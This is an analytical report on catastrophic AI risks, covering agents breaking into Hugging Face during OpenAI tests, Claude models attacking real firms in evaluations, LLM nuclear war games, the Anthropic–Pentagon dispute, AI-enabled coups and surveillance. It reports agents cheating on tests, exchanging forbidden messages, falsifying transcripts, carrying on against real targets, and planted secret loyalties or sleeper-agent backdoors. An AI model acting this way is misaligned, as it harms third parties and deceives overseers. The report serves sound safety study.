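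The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They had got the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check their methods. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

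The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether OpenAI's data were safe. After an alert about its internal systems on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

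OpenAI could have known much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and the dates in OpenAI's technical report support this. Agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, during training. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to the same kind of test but advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, the people leading the response still didn't realise how much the agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

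The exact attack would have been hard to foresee, but by late May people at OpenAI had seen that the agents' isolation was failing. That information didn't reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI refined the system with hindsight.

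### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

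In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained passwords and access to several hundred rows of company data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

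The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that publishing the package might be a real attack, but decided that the environment was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

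Anthropic began its search on 23 July, and only because another company had announced a break-in. It found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April, so at least one victim had gone without a warning for about three months. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything.

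Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models were doing what the test asked and had false information about where they were. This description is fair for much of what happened but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because correcting the model's belief about its surroundings did not make it stop.

### From break-ins to catastrophe

The damage in these cases was much smaller than a global catastrophe, and the companies could contain it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and replaced the stolen passwords. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and restricted access to its weights. Anthropic found no case of Claude trying to copy itself out of the company's control. An extinction-scale catastrophe would require either agents that people couldn't shut down or damage that people couldn't undo.

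The conditions were also unusual, because these were hacking tests in which the companies had asked the models to attack something and had removed safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into OpenAI's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is good evidence that ordinary use is safer. But a company running tens of thousands of agents can still see rare behaviour fairly often, and the experiment tested for a problem that OpenAI already knew about.

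Human error contributed at both companies. Staff can correct a faulty connection or an impossible task once they find it, but companies that set up thousands of tests will keep making such mistakes. Safety therefore depends on what an agent does when its instructions or surroundings are wrong. Since the break-in, OpenAI has been expanding the training that rewards models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

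The OpenAI case is more relevant to the research loop than the size of the damage suggests. The model that drove the attack was trained while agents were already exchanging forbidden messages, and OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Training sometimes rewarded the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more inclined to behave the same way later. A fault that people overlooked in training could therefore have carried over into the model's later behaviour, although people, not the model, were running the training.

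The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR saw no sign that agents had managed to erase evidence afterwards. More capable agents might tamper with records more successfully, which would weaken the monitoring both companies rely on.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last one we get. The incidents alone don't establish that, since these agents were caught pursuing something as minor as a test score. Much depends on whether they would have done far worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask this after such incidents, and METR estimates that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.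 The six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover this question.

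## Could military use lead to a catastrophic war?

Armed forces use AI to find targets, advise commanders and steer weapons, and some may use it to watch for nuclear attack. An error in nuclear warning could do the most harm, because it might lead to millions of deaths within an hour. The other uses could also make nuclear war more likely, by speeding up or widening a conventional war between nuclear powers.

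### What is in service

Target selection is the best-documented military use of AI. Software searches satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other data for things to attack, and people approve or reject its suggestions. Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems to carry out tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of a Guardian report. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. These figures don't show how many of the targets the software proposed or how carefully anyone checked them.

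Language models can also summarise reports for commanders and compare possible plans. Payne (2026) says in *AI Arms and Influence* that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. The American defence department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. Outsiders don't know which decisions such advice has influenced.

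An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that attack. Warships have carried guns that can do this against incoming missiles since about 1980. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say armed forces have also used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, but there has been no widespread rollout. Wider use may follow. In September 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

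Computers have helped watch for missile launches since the Cold War, but governments say little about whether they now use deep learning for this. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

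### Less time and more trust

A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. AI can speed up almost everything in a war except these flight times. If one army can find and hit targets within minutes, the other side may lose its forces unless it decides just as fast.

Emelia Probasco of CSET reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. With software, about 20 people could do work that had needed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. If 20 officers shared 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. An officer may have time to notice that a building is a hospital, but hardly enough to question the intelligence behind the software's suggestion.

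People with little time to decide tend to accept a machine's output. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A person was formally in control, but almost all of that person's information came from the system that had misidentified the aircraft. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet.

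### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. Relations between the two countries were dangerously bad. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the satellite warning of five incoming missiles was a false alarm. He later explained that he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

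Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of an attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But Petrov used knowledge that the satellite system didn't have. He asked whether an attack of this kind made sense, and some arithmetic shows why that matters. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. If the system detects every real attack, then

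P(attack, given an alarm) = a / (a + f(1 − a)).

If, to use invented numbers, the chance of an attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in a thousand, then an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. A better system that gave a hundredth as many false alarms would raise this to only 9%. In a severe crisis, with the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, an alarm from that better system would have a 99% chance of being real. An officer therefore can't judge whether an alarm is real from the system's accuracy alone.

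Software that recognised the sunlight would have spared Petrov his decision. However, people who rarely see false alarms are more likely to believe one. If false alarms became 100 times rarer but officers became 200 times more likely to act on each, the risk of acting on a false alarm would double. It is unclear whether trust would grow that much, and good training could limit the increase.

### Rapid exchanges and hidden submarines

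Two opposing systems could also escalate a clash before anyone intervened. Suppose two navies send out drones with orders to return fire. One drone mistakes a flare for a shot and fires, the other side's drones respond, and within seconds hundreds are fighting. Neither admiral wanted a battle, but each can now see that the other side attacked. During the 2010 flash crash in the stock market, an exchange could halt trading, but nobody could order both navies to stop. This kind of military escalation remains hypothetical.

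AI might also make hidden nuclear forces easier to find, the danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an enemy can locate each one with independent probability q. The enemy then finds all ten with probability q¹⁰, which is 0.1% if q is 50%, 35% if q is 90%, and 90% if q is 99%. An attacker would need nearly perfect tracking, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

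The searches might not be independent, though, because a new method that reveals one submarine may reveal all of them. A government could also fear such a method long before it existed. It might then build more weapons or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate incoming missiles, which would make a false alarm like the one in 1983 much more dangerous. But oceans are large and noisy, and navies can use AI to hide their own submarines as well as to find others. No navy has publicly shown that it can reliably track all of a rival's submarines.

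### Language models in war games

In an early test of how language models behave in simulated crises, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). They repeated the game with five models, all now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use.

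In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave teams made up of 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and had models simulate teams playing the same crisis. Models and humans broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Changing the simulated players' personalities made little difference to the models' choices, even when the instructions described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

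Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that replaced it with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the result but was not told that it was an accident.

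At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for use against military forces, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

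All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 twice chose actions just short of it, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, but accidents escalated both games to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Threats worked badly, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

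### How much do the games prove?

The rules of Payne's game may explain much of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalated more generally gained territory, so a player that made concessions usually lost ground. A large enough gain won the game outright. The instructions also described one leader as a risk-taker, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. The models' choices had no real consequences, whereas a president who orders a nuclear strike may cause the death of his own family.

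Payne replies to the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models. He points out that models with the same instructions behaved very differently and kept their habits when they switched sides. He also argues that copying the real Cold War should have made them more cautious, because its crises ended without nuclear use. This is a good answer to the charge that the setting dictated the results, but it doesn't answer the objection about scoring, since every model faced the same reward for escalating. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on all his findings.

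Jensen and colleagues removed the scoring and asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about crises. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

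The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, so there were about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. A model that almost always avoids nuclear weapons could still use them in a long crisis. The rules and pressure of the game probably account for much of the remaining gap between 47% and 95%, though the studies also used different models.

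Small changes in the question also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy. It is harder to excuse that for 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

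Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether a general would be more consistent than a model. But a staff officer who consults a model once won't know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. The war games provide some evidence that a model used as an adviser can seem restrained in one test and behave quite differently under a deadline. They provide only weak evidence of how a model would act in command, a role no government proposes to give it.

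### The defence department's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also push AI companies to allow uses the companies would rather refuse. The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

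Negotiations failed, and in early March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Contractors must now certify that they don't use Anthropic's models in their work for the military. Thubron notes that the label usually goes to companies linked to foreign adversaries and that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it.

The department used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it.

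On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

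In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) still expected a rehearing in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The court had not announced a decision by then. The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of defence department work, although other federal agencies may use it.

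A reasonable argument for the department's position is that an elected government, unlike an AI company, answers to voters for how it fights, and that a commander needs to know a tool won't refuse to work during an operation. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where there is little law. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgement in the American military had not passed by November, Frudd reports.

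The dispute shows how a state can influence what companies permit, though it doesn't show that the department planned to put Claude in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the department as a customer. Other companies have seen that they could lose the department's business by refusing its terms, and any rival that accepts them can take over Anthropic's work.

### Agreements on human control

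In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders. The statement included no way to verify compliance and did not cover the use of AI in warning systems or military advice.

Donald Trump and Xi seem to have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding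 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Such promises are hard to verify. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images can't show whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack, and a software update could remove that step overnight. A person who approves a target every 72 seconds could also count as "involved". A direct line between governments may be more useful in a crisis, because one side could explain that an attack was an accident. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

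Talks at the United Nations on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without binding rules. About 100 countries wanted them, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites a Reuters report. Decisions under the weapons convention require consensus among its 128 members, so any one can block a treaty. The members agreed only to keep working until 2028 on a possible agreement, which may not be binding.

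Antena 3 reports that Russia led the resistance, while American delegates looked for a compromise. Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement, and China said it was open to a new protocol. The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined, and the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

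### Could AI make war less likely?

Military AI could also prevent wars. A warning system that compares satellite, radar and other data may recognise a false alarm that could not be identified from one sensor alone. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, if they didn't respond by acting sooner. Better surveillance can calm unfounded fears, as satellite photographs did when they disproved the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that had worried Americans.

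Unmanned weapons can make restraint easier too. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found that harder if a pilot had died. But a government that risks no pilots may send aircraft into more dangerous places, so unmanned weapons could either increase or reduce the number of wars.

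Some war-game results are also encouraging. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. Commanders could use such simulations to learn how a crisis might go wrong before they face one. The benefits depend heavily on how the AI is used. It can add a safeguard by checking alarms, but it removes one if it shortens the time between an alarm and a launch.

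### From war to existential catastrophe

For military AI to cause an existential catastrophe, nuclear powers would first have to enter a crisis or a war, and AI would have to contribute to a nuclear strike that would not otherwise have happened. That strike would then have to escalate into an exchange in which hundreds or thousands of weapons hit cities. Even then, the catastrophe would be existential only if humanity died out or permanently lost its chance of recovery.

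The evidence is weaker for the later steps on this path. Armed forces already use AI in conventional wars, and false nuclear alarms have occurred. But no one has shown that AI has made a nuclear strike more likely, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Leaders might also stop after a first strike. Most of Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons but stopped short of all-out war.

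A full nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. The estimate depends on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which researchers dispute. Even on this estimate, more than 2 billion people would survive, many of them in countries far from the fighting.

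Extinction would therefore probably require something more, such as engineered diseases released during the war or a collapse from which the survivors never recovered. War could also lead to an existential catastrophe without destroying civilisation. A victorious government might impose a permanent tyranny on the rest of the world. Governments that feared defeat might rush much more powerful AI systems into use with little testing, and a system that people could not control might outlast the war.

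## Could rulers use AI to make their power permanent?

A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because people could never undo it. Hitler and Stalin killed millions, but their regimes ended and later generations could choose differently. Researchers use the term lock-in for a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse. Lock-in would be dangerous even under well-meaning rulers. If a world government had made its laws permanent in 1700, slavery would probably still be legal.

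### What would permanence require?

A regime can fall because its subjects revolt, because its elite splits, or because a foreign power defeats it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 0.5% chance each year of falling to a revolt, a 1% chance of falling to a split in the elite, and a 0.5% chance of falling to a foreign power. Its total chance of falling is then about 2% a year, which gives it about a 13% chance of lasting a century.

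If AI made revolt impossible and changed nothing else, the hazard would fall to 1.5% a year. The regime would have a 22% chance of lasting a century, but less than one chance in a million of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a total hazard of about 0.07% a year. Better surveillance of the population could therefore lengthen a dictatorship considerably without making it permanent.

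### Rulers depend on people

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready but didn't shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which a government's dependence on soldiers and police restrains it. The government can't treat them, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. A government with an army of drones wouldn't have to ask anyone to shoot at their neighbours. Officials can resist more quietly, by delaying an order or telling a journalist about it, and workers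 can strike. These kinds of resistance would have little effect if software did the officials' work and the economy no longer needed the workers.

AI systems could in principle also refuse unlawful orders if companies trained them to, and they could do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals, and governments may object to limits they didn't set, as the American defence department did in its dispute with Anthropic.

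Governments depend on their citizens for money as well as obedience. In the rich democracies of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of all tax revenue, so governments have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and employed. If most of a government's revenue came from the profits of a few AI companies, it could neglect schools and hospitals without losing much income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse" in their 2025 essays of that name, after the "resource curse" that political scientists have studied in oil states.

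The evidence on whether oil wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), used data from 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. AI profits would probably do the most political damage where courts and voters are already weak. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so their history may understate what could happen if AI replaced those people.

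### How a small group could seize power

Elected governments are also safer from coups when plotters need many people to carry them out. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of backing out and warning the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 8%. With five people, the chance is 77%.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how advanced AI could reduce the number of conspirators a coup needs. In one scenario, a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey no one else. Each replacement might save money or speed up a service. If the head of state later ignored an election result, the people who would have refused to help would no longer have their jobs.

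Another route, open to a company's leaders, is to build secret loyalties into its AI models. An executive could have the models trained to serve him while they appear to serve the customer. The army might test the models, find nothing wrong and build them into its weapons. Because the company uses its models to develop their successors, the loyalty could spread to later generations. Once enough of the army depended on the models, the executive could signal them to act for him.

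There is some evidence that a model can hide such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Inserting a flaw on cue is much simpler than carrying out a coup, though, and the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

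A small group could also keep the most capable system to itself and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and persuade people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually uses it to gather power. Companies already have a period of exclusive access, because they normally use their new models before releasing them. But an executive has no army and would have to take over someone else's weapons, build new ones or find allies in government. Nobody has shown that today's models would be enough for any of this.

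### Facial recognition and protest in China

The evidence from existing AI concerns more modest help for rulers than making their power permanent. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts. One contract, with a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, required a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

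When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because growing cities might have both more protests and bigger budgets, the researchers also estimated the effect using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. That estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

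It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police bought it where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours protest. Such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition. The reduction was about half where they had also bought more cameras, although cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that good administration explains the result. The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

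Police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and more of the recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism described above, with software replacing some of the people who confront crowds.

Firms that supplied the police also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract following unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on political control therefore funded innovation that could later strengthen that control. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

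### Exports of surveillance technology

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias.

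Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but not in the years just before or after. Mature democracies didn't follow this pattern. Of 23 autocracies and weak democracies that bought relatively little during unrest, five later became consolidated democracies, compared with one of 21 that bought more. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The buyers also tended to import Chinese weapons and hold less fair elections, so we can't tell how much the surveillance technology contributed.

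### Ordinary purchases

Among the 100 largest economies, about four-fifths of the deals were for "smart city" systems, which cities often buy for ordinary purposes such as managing traffic, crime and emergencies. Mature democracies made more than twice as many surveillance AI purchases per country as other states, and Beraja and colleagues found no matching decline in the quality of their elections. So buying the equipment doesn't turn a democracy into a tyranny, but later governments inherit it.

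Suppose a city installs cameras to manage traffic. The police connect them to passport photographs to find missing children, and a welfare office adds software that detects fraud and lets it employ fewer people. Each step has a good reason and may work well. A ruler who later wants to find everyone who attended a demonstration can add their faces to the search list. Far fewer officials would be in a position to object than if the state had to build the system first.

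Moscow officials presented facial-recognition cameras as a way to catch criminals. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the city's metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and a week later police arrested him there. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find him and ruled that Russia had violated his rights. The cameras helped the police identify one peaceful protester among millions of passengers, but they didn't cause the repression, since Russia was already authoritarian.

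*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, includes a story about a man who writes angry posts about his government and orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. An officer comes for him and says nobody can argue with the 99.9% accuracy of the system that flagged him. In a city of 10 million, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 10,000 innocent people. A democratic police force would have to treat these errors as a serious fault, but a ruler who wanted to frighten people might not mind them.

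### Surveillance and propaganda with language models

Language models extend surveillance from where people go to what they write. *Leaked Data Exposes a Chinese AI Censorship Machine* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag politically sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Such a model may catch complaints that a keyword filter would miss because they avoid the forbidden words. It is unclear who built the system or whether anyone used it.

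Much of the other public evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users type. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, the company banned accounts used to write sales pitches for a tool said to send Chinese authorities live reports on protests in the West. Another user asked ChatGPT to help plan a social media "probe" that would search for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. A third wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used the probe.

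OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The model refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports described fake obituaries for a living dissident and officers who posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a critic.

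The user claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that teams there had tried Chinese open models, which a government can run on its own computers, where no foreign company can refuse its requests. One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims but couldn't verify them all. If they are roughly true, AI was still some way from replacing the large human staff it was helping. The harassment may have mattered more than the propaganda, since the user reported that some dissidents had given up entirely.

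OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that produced cartoons against American trade policy and also sought help designing systems to monitor social media. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". That warning goes beyond the reported cases, in which people used a chatbot for drafting and planning. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject, because one campaign in the report opposed building American data centres.

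### Why regimes might still fall

Insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have, and street cameras do little to stop a disloyal general. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings 32 (11%) and foreign intervention 16 (5%).

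This objection is strong today but weakens as AI replaces more people. A general can't lead his brigades against the president if they consist of drones that the president controls. Some insiders would remain, however, and the few engineers who maintained the drones might become more dangerous to the president than any general had been.

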